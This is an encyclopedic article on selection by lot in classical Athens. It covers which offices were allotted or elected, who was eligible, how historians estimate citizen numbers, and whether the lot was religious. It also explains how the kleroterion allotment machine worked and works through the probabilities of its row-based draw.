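# Selection by lot in classical Athens: the kleroterion, the allotted offices and the offices kept for election

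## What did Athens fill by lot, and who could be drawn?

Selection by lot, also called allotment or sortition, means choosing people for public office by a random draw. The most famous example is classical Athens, where citizens came to fill most public posts this way under the democracy (508/7 to 322 BC). By the fourth century they drew lots every year for a Council of 500, a pool of 6,000 jurors and several hundred magistrates, who ran the city's daily business. They still elected their generals and a few officials who handled money. For some of the draws they used a machine called the kleroterion, a slab with columns of slots for name tickets. Malkin and Blok (2024), in *Drawing Lots*, find that Greeks had used lots for many purposes for nearly three centuries before the democracy.

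The territory of the Athenian city-state, Attica, extended up to seventy kilometres from the city. Pritchard (2019), in *The Physical Parameters of Athenian Democracy*, estimates that Athens was ten times the size of an average Greek state and had ten times as many people in the fourth century. Two short oligarchies interrupted the democracy, in 411 and 404/3. The democracy ended when Macedon defeated Athens and imposed a property qualification for citizenship.

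### The institutions

Citizens registered in demes, the 139 villages and town districts that were the smallest units of the system. In 508/7 the reformer Cleisthenes grouped the demes into ten tribes, each with demes from the city, the coast and the inland country. The tribe Antiochis, for example, had one deme in the city (Alopeke, the deme of Socrates), six near Cape Sounion and three inland that lay several kilometres apart (Demont 2010, *Allotment and Democracy in Ancient Greece*). Its members shared no old local ties. Most draws were held tribe by tribe, so a board of ten usually had one man from each.

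Most of what historians know about the working of this government comes from one treatise, the *Constitution of the Athenians*, written in Aristotle's school in the 330s or 320s BC. Frederic Kenyon's translation circulates online as Aristotle (2008), *The Athenian Constitution*. (Where Kenyon writes "elected by lot" he means drawn.)

The Assembly was the meeting of the citizens at large. It met about forty times a year, four times in each tenth of the year, and voted on matters such as war, the grain supply and treaties. Some of its decisions needed a quorum of 6,000. It could vote only on business the Council had already considered.

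The Council had a good deal of influence over what the Assembly discussed. Its 500 members, fifty from each tribe, met every day except holidays. The fifty from one tribe acted as a standing committee for a tenth of the year, ate together at public expense and called the meetings. The Council also inspected the warships and public buildings, and supervised the boards that leased the silver mines and collected the city's money. Each deme had a fixed number of its tribe's seats. Halai Aixonides, for example, had six, and the small deme of Halimous had three.

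The courts had no professional judges. Juries of 201 heard private suits worth up to 1,000 drachmas, juries of 401 heard larger private suits, and juries of 501 or more heard public prosecutions. Much of the work was political, since jurors tried magistrates accused of theft or bribery and men accused of proposing illegal decrees in the Assembly.

Most of the magistrates had narrow tasks. One board checked weights and measures in the markets, and another made sure bakers priced their loaves in line with the price of wheat. The City Commissioners stopped householders from building out into the street. A board called the Eleven ran the prison and executed confessed thieves. The nine archons, once the chief magistrates of Athens, still ranked above these boards in dignity but no longer in power. By this time they mainly prepared cases for the courts and managed festivals.

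The table sets out how a citizen came to each kind of public role in the time of the treatise.

| Way in | Role | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Lot | Member of the Council | 500 a year |
| Lot | Juror | A pool of 6,000 a year, with further draws on each court day |
| Lot | Magistrate for routine administration, including the archons and the treasurers of Athena | Several hundred a year |
| Vote | Generals and all other military officers; the main finance officers; the superintendent of springs; a few others | Ten generals and some dozens more |
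| Open to any citizen who came | Attending, speaking and voting in the Assembly | No limit |
| Age | Public arbitrator, who tried to settle private suits before they reached a jury | Every citizen in his sixtieth year |

Arbitrators were unusual in that the lot only decided which disputes each man took. Service itself was compulsory for the whole age group, under penalty of losing civic rights.

The number of magistrates is the least certain figure here. Aristotle gives some 700 at home for the fifth century. The allotted offices he describes individually for his own day, which Demont lists, add up to fewer than 300 places, including assistants. His descriptions are incomplete, since he includes the guards of the dockyards among the allotted officials only in an aside in a later chapter. The fourth-century total was therefore probably above 300, but the treatise supports little more precision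 than "several hundred".

### Who could be drawn

A citizen was a man with two citizen parents, under a law that the statesman Pericles carried in 451/0 BC. At eighteen he came before his deme, whose members voted on oath whether he was old enough, free and of lawful birth. A young man whom the deme rejected as unfree could appeal to a court, but if he lost, the city sold him into slavery. The Council then checked the ages of those enrolled and fined any deme that had admitted a boy too young. The new citizen spent two years in military training and garrison duty before joining the others.

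A young citizen had to wait about ten years, until he was thirty, before he could enter most draws. Aristotle says that jurors had to be over thirty, owe nothing to the state and have kept their civic rights. No source on democratic Athens gives the age limit for the Council, but the historian Mogens Herman Hansen reconstructed it from the bronze name tickets, called pinakia, that candidates used in the draws. Hansen (2006) points out that a speech by Demosthenes shows the same ticket served for the Council and for other magistracies. Surviving tickets from the second quarter of the fourth century show that it also served for the juries. Since a juror had to be thirty, a man must have been thirty before he got a ticket, and the limit must have covered all these posts. Known careers are consistent with this, since Hansen counts at least a hundred Athenians who held office in their thirties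 or later and knows of no certain case of a man in his twenties.

The law still divided citizens into four property classes, barred the lowest, the thetes, from every office, and reserved the treasurerships of Athena for the richest. By the time of Aristotle's treatise, nobody enforced either restriction. Candidates asked for their class never said they were thetes, and a man drawn by lot as treasurer served, he reports, "even though he be quite a poor man".

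Historians disagree more about whether citizens had to volunteer. The German historian Eberhard Ruschenbusch argued that demes drew their councillors from the whole register, so that every citizen over thirty would eventually have to serve. Hansen thinks the lot chose among men who had already put themselves forward. He answers that ancient sources show men competing for their deme's seats, which would be strange if the deme was conscripting people to fill them. He also thinks Ruschenbusch misread a dubious entry in late dictionaries. Hansen's case seems better to me, though he allows that a small deme short of candidates may have pressed its members hard to serve.

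No one else could be drawn. Women of citizen family could pass on citizenship but could not attend the Assembly, sit on a jury or hold any of these offices. Resident foreigners, called metics, had to pay taxes and do military service but had no vote. Slaves had no political rights.

The sizes of these groups are uncertain. One ancient count survives, from the late fourth century, when Demetrius of Phalerum governed Athens. It lists 21,000 Athenians, 10,000 metics and 400,000 *oiketai*, a word that can mean slaves or members of households. Akrigg (2019), in *Population Size 2*, finds general agreement that 400,000 slaves is far too many. Modern estimates of the number of slaves range from 20,000 to 115,000, partly because they refer to different dates and partly because historians disagree about how far down the social scale slave-owning went. Hansen's low estimate for the whole population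 of Attica is about 150,000, and his high estimate is 250,000 to 300,000. On those figures, adult male citizens would have made up between a tenth and a seventh of the inhabitants, and those over thirty a smaller share.

### How many citizens there were

Historians disagree about whether fourth-century Athens had about 21,000 adult male citizens or about 31,000. Karl Julius Beloch started the dispute in 1886 with the low figure but had adopted the high one by 1922. The number matters for the lot because it determines how often a man was likely to be drawn. There were 62 citizens for every seat on the Council if the high figure is right, and 42 if the low one is.

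Hansen defends the higher number mainly by arguing from the Council's rules. A man could serve on the Council only twice in his life. Each day one councillor became president by lot, for a night and a day, and nobody could hold that post twice. An ordinary Athenian year had 354 days, so the Council needed 354 different presidents. If it had been full of men in their second term, it would have run out of eligible candidates, because many of them would already have been president. Hansen concludes that no more than about 100 of the 500 councillors can have been in their second term, so Athens needed about 400 new councillors every year. He then applies a model life table, a standard schedule of death rates, for a population with a life expectancy of about 25, and gets a minimum of 17,800 adult male citizens.

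That is below 21,000, so the rules alone do not settle the question. But the low figure looks less plausible given the age at which men served. Hansen could fix the ages of 38 politically active councillors, and their average age at a first or only term was 44. With 21,000 citizens, about 700 young men came of age each year, and on his survival rates roughly 450 of them would still be alive at forty. Finding 400 first-time councillors a year would then have taken nearly every citizen who lived that long. Hansen also estimates that at least 5,000 citizens left between 365 and 351 to settle on Samos and in the Thracian Chersonese, which would have left only 16,000 at home.

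I find this persuasive, but the argument is much weaker if one accepts conscription, and 38 men is a small sample. The lists of military trainees also fit neither estimate well. They suggest about 500 trainees a year in the 330s, when 21,000 citizens should have produced 700 and 30,000 about 1,000. Many young men are therefore missing from the lists on either estimate, and more are missing if Hansen's total is right. Demont's claim that there could not have been fewer than 30,000 citizens is stronger than the evidence supports.

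Akrigg (2019), in *Population and Economy in Classical Athens*, argues that the population grew very large in the fifth century and then fell dramatically in the century's last three decades, during the Peloponnesian War. He bases his estimate of citizen numbers on Thucydides' figures for the Athenian infantry in 431 BC, which a reviewer in the Bryn Mawr Classical Review (2020) calls the most important single piece of evidence. Ancient writers' round figures of 20,000 or 30,000 citizens are little help, because such numbers were a conventional way of saying "a great many".

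### The sources

Until 1891 historians had to study the Athenian lot without the *Constitution of the Athenians*. The British Museum had bought the papyrus in 1888, and Kenyon recognised the text two years later. It had been copied onto the back of old financial accounts in the late first or early second century AD. *Democracy and the Lot* (Crochetière 2013) explains that the work must have been written after 335 BC, because it describes a scheme of military training that began in 335/4, and before the democracy ended, because it shows no knowledge of that event. Its style and its disagreements with the *Politics* suggest that one of Aristotle's pupils wrote it.

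The Constitution of the Athenians has two parts, and historians trust the second much more. The first part, whose opening is lost, is a history of the constitution that is muddled in places and sometimes wrong. It credits the early lawgiver Draco with a council of 401 chosen by lot, in a constitution that Hansen calls imagined. The second part, from chapter 42 on, describes institutions that the writer could observe. The papyrus has gaps in the last chapters, on the courts, which editors have to fill by conjecture. The writer also describes his own day, so a procedure he reports for the 320s may not have existed under Pericles a century earlier.

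Inscriptions provide a check because they record who actually served. They are also more informative about the later period. The demes' quotas of Council seats, for example, probably go back to Cleisthenes, but no inscription attests them before the fourth century (Hansen 1983, *Political Activity and the Organization of Attica in the Fourth Century B.C.*). The archaeological evidence includes the name tickets, pieces of the allotment machines and the Assembly's meeting place on the Pnyx hill, whose size Hansen used to work out how many citizens could attend.

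Court speeches contain much detail about public life, but they need careful reading because the speakers were trying to win. In one, a man from Halimous fighting to keep his citizenship implies that his deme had only about 85 members, which would barely have been enough to supply its three councillors a year. Hansen suspects him of understating the deme's size to make the vote against him look like the work of a clique. Comedy needs similar care. Aristophanes' *Wasps* is about old men addicted to jury service, but the play doesn't show how many real jurors were like that.

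The writers who discuss the lot in general terms mostly disliked the democracy that used it. In the *Republic*, Plato says democracy begins when the poor kill or exile their opponents and then share out the offices, mostly by lot. An anonymous pamphleteer whom modern scholars call the Old Oligarch, writing sometime between about 430 and 413 BC, thought the whole constitution was bad, though he admitted that the Athenians were good at preserving it. No treatise by a democrat survives, so historians have to infer what ordinary Athenians saw in the lot from the rules they made and from the remarks that speakers expected a jury to like.

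## When did Athens begin to use the lot, and was it a religious act?

The earliest known examples of Greeks drawing lots are in Homer. When the Greeks at Troy need a champion to fight Hector, the candidates drop marked lots into a helmet, and the man whose lot jumps out fights him. A god disguised as a soldier claims to be one of seven brothers who drew lots to decide which of them went to war. The brothers Zeus, Poseidon and Hades drew lots for the sky, the sea and the underworld. Demont points out that seniority could not settle the matter, since Zeus is the eldest in the *Iliad* and the youngest in Hesiod's *Theogony*.

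Families and cities did much the same. Brothers divided their father's estate into shares agreed in advance and drew for them, so the eldest had no advantage. According to Herodotus, the people of the island of Thera chose who would settle Cyrene by drawing lots among the sons of every household with more than one. Lots were also used when shares were equal in number but differed in quality. Malkin and Blok (2024), in *Greeks Drawing Lots*, give the example of Odysseus, who shares out captured goats by lot even though each ship gets nine, because a crew simply handed the skinny old goats would have had a grievance.

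Some of the evidence for these early draws is indirect. At Megara Hyblaia, a colony in Sicily, archaeologists have found equal plots of land from the first generation of settlement. Malkin and Blok assume that the settlers drew lots for such plots, partly because the poet Archilochus mentions *kleroi* at Syracuse. But *kleros* could mean a plot of land as well as a lot, so the word alone does not prove a draw. The related verb *lanchano* is better evidence. Malkin and Blok count about 73 per cent of its uses down to the mid-fourth century as references to drawing lots.

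None of these draws gave a man authority over his fellow citizens for a year. Blok argues that Greeks found it much harder to accept choosing officials by lot, because office was an honour that they traditionally gave for birth, wealth or merit. She compares this with modern research by the psychologist Willem Hofstee, who found that people accept a lottery for goods that everyone has an equal claim to, but think it unjust when the prize normally goes to the better qualified. In the *Iliad*, Achilles complains that cowards and heroes get the same share. Blok finds the earliest allotted office in Greece at Athens, shortly after 594 BC. She finds no other city that certainly drew officials by lot before the second quarter of the fifth century.

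### Solon and the archons

The early history of the political lot mostly concerns the nine archons. The table gives the stages described in the *Constitution of the Athenians*.

| Period | How candidates reached the list | Final choice | Property classes admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under Solon, from 594/3 | Each of the four old tribes selected ten | Lot among the forty | The richest two |
| Before 487/6 | No list mentioned | Vote | The richest two |
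| From 487/6 | The demes selected 500 | Lot, tribe by tribe | The richest two |
| From 457/6 | Selection as before | Lot | The richest three |
| By the 330s or 320s | Each tribe drew ten by lot | A second lot | All four in practice |

Solon was archon in 594/3, when the Athenians asked him to mediate between rich and poor. Historians call the selection procedure credited to him *klerosis ek prokriton*, drawing lots from a preselected list. The tribes listed forty men they considered fit to serve, and the archons were drawn by lot from that list, so each candidate had a 22.5 per cent chance of becoming an archon.

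Aristotle appears to contradict this in the *Politics*. He writes that Solon kept the existing election of magistrates (1273b) and gave the people only the power they needed, which was to elect officials and call them to account (1274a). The pupil who probably wrote the *Constitution* may have used different sources, which would explain the conflict but not establish which version is right.

Some historians suspect that the *Constitution* projects later practice back onto Solon. Crochetière cites Geoffrey de Ste. Croix, who made this argument about the allotted juries that the treatise also traces to Solon. The same argument applies to the archons. The writer connects Solon's procedure with a custom of his own day, when each tribe still picked ten candidates before the final draw, and he may have worked backwards from that custom. His one explicit proof, the surviving law on the treasurers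 of Athena, supports only his claim about property classes. Demont adds a possible motive, since some critics of the democracy in Aristotle's day liked to appeal to Solon, and selection by lot confined to men of good family would have suited them.

Other historians accept that Solon used the lot. Demont finds it plausible as an aristocratic device, like the choice of a champion in Homer. The two texts also differ less than they appear to, because a draw among selected candidates still begins with an election. Malkin and Blok think that Solon intended the lot to reduce competition within the elite, and that the Athenians returned to voting alone after a few years.

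What happened next gives this some support. Aristotle reports that in the fifth year after Solon's reforms the Athenians could not agree on an archon, and that they failed again four years later. Damasias then held the post for two years and two months until his opponents drove him out. Such quarrels are easier to understand if votes decided the result, although a dispute over the list of candidates could also have stopped a draw. The later notice about 487/6 is also ambiguous. It calls that year's draw the first "since the tyranny", meaning the rule of Pisistratus and his sons, which implies that there had been a draw before the tyranny. Yet it adds that all the earlier archons had been elected. A short experiment with the lot under Solon would explain both remarks reasonably well, but this is a reconstruction.

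### From Cleisthenes to the double draw

Cleisthenes' best-attested use of the lot was in forming the ten tribes. He sorted the demes of each region into ten groups and assigned the groups to the tribes by lot. Historians have questioned whether he actually drew lots. Crochetière thinks the literary evidence and the reconstructed map of the tribes make a draw convincing, and points out that it would have prevented him from arranging the districts to his own advantage. Demont notes, however, that archaeologists have wondered whether he did preserve his family's influence.

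The archons of 487/6 are the first who historians can say with reasonable confidence were chosen by lot. The number of candidates is less certain. The *Constitution* gives 500 in chapter 22, but chapter 8 mentions ten from each tribe, which implies 100. A copyist may have written the wrong numeral, as seems to have happened elsewhere in the treatise, or the writer may have confused the candidates with the 500 members of the Council, who also came from the demes. Both figures could also be right, if the Athenians later reduced the number of candidates.

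The difference affects how much the preliminary selection mattered. Nine places among 100 candidates gave each man a 9 per cent chance, while nine among 500 gave him less than 2 per cent. With 500 candidates, the demes did little more than exclude people, and the lot largely decided who served. The smaller figure is easier to believe for a post open only to the two richest classes, but the text is not conclusive.

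No ancient writer explains why the Athenians made the change. Malkin and Blok again suggest a wish to reduce rivalry within the elite rather than a belief in political equality. The timing fits this, since the Athenians had just begun to use ostracism, a vote to exile a man for ten years, against people they thought too powerful. But *Archons and Strategoi* (2015) warns that practically no facts survive about Athenian internal politics between Cleisthenes and 480, so historians have been free to imagine hidden plans. For example, the elected generals later overshadowed the archons, but that does not prove that anyone in 487/6 intended it.

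Thirty years later, in 457/6, the Athenians opened the archonship to the zeugitae, men whose land produced at least 200 measures a year, and Mnesitheides became the first archon from that class. Aristotle says this was the only change to the method at the time, so the preliminary selection was still in use.

At some unknown date after that, the tribes stopped choosing their ten candidates and drew them by lot instead. They kept the second draw, even though it no longer affected anyone's chances. If *n* men in a tribe wanted its one place on the board, each had a 10/*n* chance of reaching the list and then a 1/10 chance of being picked from it, which comes to 1/*n*, the same as in a single draw. The double draw makes most sense as a relic of a system in which the tribes chose the candidates.

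### When did Athens first draw the Council?

The *Constitution* credits Solon with a council of 400 and Cleisthenes with the Council of 500, but does not explain how the members of either were chosen, so historians have had to infer this from the surrounding reforms. According to Crochetière, P. J. Rhodes, and apparently Hansen too, hold that the first councillors may have been elected, since the archons still were. Josiah Ober thinks Cleisthenes would have kept elections to reassure the elite, who were losing power to poorer citizens.

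Crochetière herself favours the view that councillors were chosen by lot from the beginning, as does the political theorist Oliver Dowlen. Her better argument is that Cleisthenes had just used the lot to form the tribes from which the councillors came. She also cites Draco's allotted council as a precedent, but that council was probably imaginary.

Malkin and Blok date the regular allotment of councillors to the late 460s and credit it to the reformer Ephialtes. By then the Athenians had been choosing archons by lot for over twenty years, so the method was familiar and carried the prestige of the highest office. This dating is attractive, but it too is an inference. Aristotle reports that Ephialtes took powers from the Areopagus, a council of former archons, and divided them among the Council, the Assembly and the courts. He mentions no change in how councillors were chosen. The regular allotment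 of councillors could therefore have begun at any time between 508/7 and the late 460s.

### Did the gods choose?

The French historian Numa Denis Fustel de Coulanges argued in the nineteenth century that Athenians drew lots to learn the will of the gods. His theory suits the archons best, because they had religious duties. The king archon's wife also went through a ritual marriage to the god Dionysus. Gustave Glotz and Victor Ehrenberg supported the religious view in the early twentieth century.

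James Wycliffe Headlam, whose book on the Athenian lot appeared in 1891, objected that religious explanations came from looking only at the archonship. He allowed that religious feeling may have played some part there, but thought it could not explain why the lot was used for so many other offices. This is a strong objection, since it is hard to see a religious reason for choosing inspectors of weights and measures by lot. Athenians also examined each man after the draw and could reject him. This seems hard to reconcile with a belief that a god had chosen him, though a pious city might still have wanted to check that he was eligible.

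Hansen goes further and denies that any reliable source clearly proves an original religious meaning. This silence is weaker evidence against a religious origin than it seems, because no ancient source explains the introduction of the lot in secular terms either. The only surviving recommendation of the lot, as Malkin and Blok observe, is a few lines in Herodotus, where a Persian speaker praises allotted office together with accountability and public debate but gives no religious reason.

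Demont thinks Hansen dismisses religion too quickly, and he makes a good case from the prayers before the draw in Homer. Before the duel with Hector, the Greeks ask Zeus to let the lot fall on Ajax, Diomedes or Agamemnon, which would make little sense unless they thought Zeus could influence the draw. But Homer is describing the choice of a hero in a legendary war, several centuries before the Athenians chose market inspectors by lot.

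The evidence from Athens itself is weaker. The orator Aeschines mentions that the magistrates in charge held the draw for offices in the sanctuary of Theseus. Demont takes the location as a sign that the procedure kept a sacred character. The location does show that the draw was solemn, but Athenians conducted all kinds of public business under the protection of the gods. It is equally compatible with a god choosing the winner and a god watching over a fair procedure.

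Demont also cites an inscription which orders that a decree honouring some councillors be carved on a stone kleroterion and set up in the precinct where the draw had taken place. He asks whether the machines had become sacred objects. However, modern editors supplied the words about the precinct to fill a gap in the stone, and the surviving machines of this kind date from around 164/3 BC, long after the classical democracy.

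His most interesting case is from 352/1, when the Athenians wanted to know whether to rent out part of the sacred land at Eleusis or leave it uncultivated. They wrote the two options on identical strips of tin. The president of the Council folded the strips in front of the people, shook them in a bronze vase, and put one into a gold vase and the other into a silver one. Three envoys then went to Delphi and asked Apollo whether the city should follow the strip in the gold vase or the one in the silver vase. The answer was to leave the land uncultivated.

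Demont regards this as clear proof of the importance of divine will in allotment. He infers that the priestess at Delphi must have chosen between the vases by some kind of lot, although the decree does not describe her method. If he is right, the Athenians accepted a random draw as a god's answer. But the draw in Athens had the more practical purpose of hiding which option was in which vase, so that neither the envoys nor the priestess could steer the result. The Athenians then had to send to Delphi for Apollo's decision, and nobody describes a similar step in the selection of magistrates.

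Malkin's position centres on the distinction between lot oracles, which people consulted to learn what a god wanted, and draws that shared out goods, chose individuals, set turns or mixed groups together. In the second type, the participants decided to hold a draw and agreed to accept the outcome, while the gods presided without picking the winner. His clearest example is the draw by which Zeus, Poseidon and Hades divided the world, since they were gods themselves and would hardly have needed a draw to discover the gods' will. He also points out that people at Delphi drew lots both for divination and for their turn to consult the oracle.

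An inscription from Nakone, a small town in Sicily, can be cited for both views. It records a settlement after a civil war. Arbitrators put the names of thirty leading partisans from each side into two urns and drew one from each, so that every pair consisted of former enemies. They added three neutral citizens to each pair and declared the five men brothers. Demont stresses that the town called on the gods and ordered a sacrifice, while Malkin sees a draw designed to mix a divided community. Malkin's reading explains the procedure better, because the use of two urns left to chance only which enemies were paired. Still, his scheme does not quite account for the prayer before Hector's duel, and his co-author allows "a tinge of divine selection" in the draws for priesthoods that may have inspired Solon.

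Demont's best literary evidence comes from Book III of Plato's *Laws*. Plato lists seven claims to rule, including age, strength and knowledge, and ends with that of the winner of a draw, which he calls dear to the gods. Demont concludes that the lot had above all a religious meaning for fourth-century readers. In Book VI, however, Plato associates the judgement of Zeus with a different kind of equality, which gives more honour to better men. He accepts some use of the lot to avoid angering the people, and wants the citizens to pray that god and good fortune will guide it towards justice. People who pray this way must think a god can influence a draw, but they need not believe that every result is a divine decision.

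## How did the kleroterion make a random choice?

By the 330s BC, an Athenian could watch the draw happen on a machine, the kleroterion. It was probably about as tall as a man, with columns of ticket slots set in a frame like the front of a small temple. A funnel at the top led into a tube down the left side. An official poured black and white cubes into the funnel and released them one at a time at the bottom. Each cube determined whether a whole row of tickets was selected or rejected.

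### One draw, step by step

The only detailed ancient account of the kleroterion in use is in Aristotle's *Athenian Constitution*, which describes the selection of jurors. Each tribe had its own entrance to the courts, with two machines and ten chests. Its jurors belonged to ten sections of roughly equal size, lettered from alpha to kappa. Each juror carried a boxwood ticket with his name, his father's name, his deme and the letter of his section. Each of the nine archons ran the draw for his own tribe, and a clerk ran it for the tenth.

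1. Every man who wanted to serve that day dropped his ticket into the chest marked with his letter.
2. A servant shook the chests, and the archon drew one ticket from each. Its owner became the ticket-hanger for his section and was sure of a place on a jury.
3. The ticket-hanger took the tickets out of the chest and put them into the column with the same letter. Each machine had five columns.
4. The archon poured in the cubes. He used one white cube for every five jurors he needed, and black cubes for the remaining rows.
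5. He let the cubes out one by one, beginning with the top row. A white cube selected all five men in the row and a black cube rejected all five.
6. A crier called out the names of the chosen men, who went on to a further draw for their courts. The ticket-hangers gave the others their tickets back.

The fifth step is partly a reconstruction and follows IRAA, the French institute for research on ancient architecture, which has built several working replicas. Aristotle never states outright that a cube decided a whole row. *Kleroterion* (2023), a report on a digital model of the machine, treats the question as open but prefers rows, mainly because a separate cube for each name would have taken far too long. Aristotle's ratio of one white cube for every five jurors is better evidence. It makes sense if each cube selected five men at once, one from each of the machine's five columns.

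### How Dow identified the machine

For more than forty years after the treatise came to light, scholars misread this passage. Kenyon translated *kleroterion* as a room for drawing lots, and Crochetière notes that most people still understood the word that way when Headlam wrote his book. Kenyon's version gives each tribe two rooms with five bars in each, which makes the purpose of the bars hard to picture. The German scholar Hommel argued in 1927 that kleroteria were urns. Boegehold thinks this mistake spoiled Hommel's explanation of the tokens jurors carried.

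Excavators in the centre of Athens had meanwhile been finding small, unexplained slabs with rows of notches on the front. Sterling Dow, an American archaeologist, noticed that two of them had decrees on the back, both from 164/3 BC. One was the decree already cited in the debate about religion, which ordered the secretary to carve it on a "stone kleroterion", so the notched slab had to be the kleroterion. As Demont describes, Dow soon concluded that the notches held name tickets, that a groove down the side held a tube, and that Aristotle's five bars were columns of notches. Dow published the stones in 1937, and two years later he used them to explain the jury courts in *Aristotle, the Kleroteria, and the Courts*.

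The identification is secure, even though editors have had to restore much of both decrees. One slab preserves the whole word *kleroterion* and the first letters of the word for "stone". The other preserves only *kler-*, but it also has the beginning of the word for a sacred precinct, which gave the editors better grounds for restoring that word than the first slab alone. Papazarkadas, in *Courts, Magistrates and Allotment Procedures*, thinks the precinct may have been the shrine of Theseus.

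The eleven fragments Dow listed vary a good deal. The most complete has a single column of slots, while the largest may come from a machine with nearly a thousand slots. Two of the machines have a shallow panel above the slots. Dow thought the panel held a strip of papyrus with the name of a tribe or a court, while Papazarkadas suggests a thin plaque of wood or metal. With a changeable label, officials could have used one machine for different draws.

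### The name tickets

Far more tickets than machines survive, because the Athenians made tickets of bronze for part of the fourth century. John Kroll catalogued them in *Athenian Bronze Allotment Plates* (1972). Demont, drawing on this catalogue, describes two kinds of stamp. One is an owl, copied from the back of the three-obol coin that paid a juror for a day, so tickets with the owl probably belonged to jurors. The other is a gorgon, which probably marked tickets for the draws that chose magistrates. But the two stamps cannot always have marked separate tickets, since Hansen's argument about the age limit depends on the same ticket having been used in both kinds of draw.

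Officials often erased the name on a ticket and put a new one in its place, sometimes several times. On number 92 in Kroll's catalogue, the name of Diodoros of Phrearrhioi covers that of Phainippos of Oe. Their demes belonged to different tribes, so Demont supposes, probably rightly, that the ticket went back to some central office before Diodoros received it. His claim that the reuse of tickets is striking evidence of yearly rotation in office is much less convincing. A ticket allowed a man to enter draws whether or not he ever won one, and it could have become free because he died or moved abroad.

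Some tickets come from graves. Demont wonders whether their owners died in office, but only jurors seem to have had to return their tickets. Other men could keep theirs for life, and a family might well have buried a man's ticket with him as a sign of his standing.

### What is conjecture

Most of the surviving machines are much later than the draw they help to explain. Papazarkadas points out that only one has a firm date, 162/1 BC, from the archon named on it. Four more, including one he was the first to publish, carry the name of Habron, a treasurer in charge of court fees. The epigraphist Stephen Tracy dated Habron's machines to about 180 BC from the style of the lettering. Papazarkadas prefers the 160s because Habron was still active in the mid-150s, nobody else is known to have held his office before the middle of the century, and the Council seems to have been replacing its machines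 in the 160s.

If Papazarkadas is right, the two decrees of 164/3 are on machines that the Athenians had just taken out of use. He connects the new equipment with Athens' recovery of Delos in 167, which would have brought more trade and therefore more lawsuits and more juries to draw. He concedes that the explanation may be too simple, but the dates fit it well.

About 160 years separate Aristotle's description from the best-dated stones. The *Kleroterion* report places the marble fragments in the fourth century, which is far too early for the dated ones. Historians who use the later stones to interpret Aristotle have to assume that the design stayed much the same. This is reasonable because his five bars closely match the columns of slots, but details such as the size of the machines could easily have changed.

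The machines Aristotle saw were probably wooden. The jury courts alone needed twenty of them, and twenty marble slabs ought to have left more traces. The description of a kleroterion as "stone" is only weak evidence that there were other kinds, because Athenian decrees also regularly asked for a "stone slab".

No part of the release mechanism survives. The stones preserve the funnel and the groove for the tube, and Agora Excavations' *Fragment of an allotment machine (kleroterion)* shows holes on the left side of one stone for a lost attachment. The tube was probably bronze. Dow proposed a mechanism for releasing the cubes one at a time, but J. D. Bishop, in *The Cleroterium* (1970), was uneasy about some of the mechanical details and proposed a different one. The digital modellers agree with Bishop that the tube must have been removable, and think that the cone at the top of Dow's tube would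 not have worked. They left the release mechanism out of their model.

One workable design has two pins across the tube. The lower pin holds up the bottom cube, and the upper pin holds back the others. When the operator pulls the lower pin, one cube drops out. He then puts the lower pin back and pulls the upper one, so that the next cube slides down. The modellers think Aristotle's "cubes" were more probably spheres, while the French team uses cubes. The shape affects how easily the tube jams but not the odds, because the order of the colours is fixed once the pieces are in the tube.

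Modern replicas can at least show which designs are practical. CNRS Images (2017) has a photograph of a limestone replica that a robot carved. IRAA began with cardboard models, then had a robot carve a replica, and finally hired a sculptor to make one in marble from Mount Pentelicus with ancient methods. Its researchers wanted to know how much space a draw needed and how long it took, neither of which Aristotle mentions. They announced a public test for 4 October 2024 in the Agora, the old civic centre of Athens, to choose 25 jurors from 150 people. With five columns, this would mean thirty rows, five white cubes and twenty-five black ones. Equality by Lot's *The French School of Athens builds a kleroterion* (2025) carries a newspaper's description of the replica as a faithful copy, which can be true only of the stone because the original mechanism has not survived.

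### What did a column stand for?

Modern descriptions often say that each column held the tickets of one tribe, as Demont does for the selection of both councillors and judges. The *Kleroterion* report assumes that the jury draw used two machines with five columns each because there were ten tribes. The caption of the CNRS photograph contains a different mistake, describing each column as a social class and the draw as a way of taking equal numbers from every class.

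None of these versions fits the jury draw that Aristotle describes. Each tribe had two machines to itself, and the five columns on each machine stood for five of the tribe's ten sections. The first machine presumably took sections alpha to epsilon and the second zeta to kappa. A white cube therefore selected five men from the same tribe. The juries still included men from every tribe because each tribe held its own draw at its own entrance. Aristotle does not connect the sections with wealth.

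Some machines probably had a column for each tribe. The Agora fragment with the holes dates from a period when Athens had twelve tribes. Its excavators think the Council used it to choose committees with members from every tribe except the one holding the presidency. On a machine with eleven columns, a single white cube would pick a whole committee, one man from each of the other tribes.

One of Dow's two inscribed slabs also suits the Council. It had 300 slots in six columns of fifty. A matching pair would have had twelve columns and 600 slots, enough for fifty councillors from each of twelve tribes. The numbers fit, but no second machine has been found, so this too is a reconstruction.

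### The chances in a draw by rows

Suppose one machine has five full columns of twenty tickets, and the archon needs 25 jurors from these 100 men. (This leaves out the ticket-hangers, who already had their places.) There are twenty rows, so he pours in twenty cubes, five white and fifteen black. Every row, from top to bottom, has the same chance of getting a white cube, so each man has a 5 in 20 chance of serving, or 25 per cent.

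Drawing by rows affects who serves together. Two men in the same row are selected or rejected together, so the chance that both serve is 25 per cent, the same as for each man alone. Two men in different rows both serve only if both rows get a white cube, and the chance of that is 5/20 × 4/19, or about 5.3 per cent. If each man were selected independently with a 25 per cent chance, the chance for any pair would be 6.25 per cent.

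This dependence does not make the draw less fair to individuals, since each man's chance of selection stays the same. It also usefully ensures that the machine always selects exactly five men from each section, because every white cube takes one man from each column. However, it reduces the variety of possible juries. Once the tickets are in their slots, only 15,504 different groups of 25 can result, whereas drawing 25 names freely from the 100 could produce more than 10²³.

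The reduced variety would matter if friends could arrange to be in the same rows. Imagine that twenty of the 100 men belong to one political group, four in each section. They will get five of the 25 places on average, however their tickets are arranged. If their tickets are well mixed, their chance of getting ten or more places is only about 0.7 per cent. If they fill four complete rows, that chance rises to about 25 per cent, but they also have a 28 per cent chance of getting no places at all. A group that wanted to dominate an occasional jury might accept that risk. The later draw for courts would have worked against such a group by splitting up the men from a winning row.

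This is why it was important to shake the tickets as well as the cubes. If the tickets are thoroughly mixed before anyone hangs them, two men from different sections have a 1/20 chance of ending up in the same row. Their chance of both serving is therefore 1/20 × 25 per cent plus 19/20 × 5.26 per cent, or exactly 6.25 per cent, the same as in separate draws. Two men from the same section always have the lower chance of 5.26 per cent, because they share a column and can never share a row.

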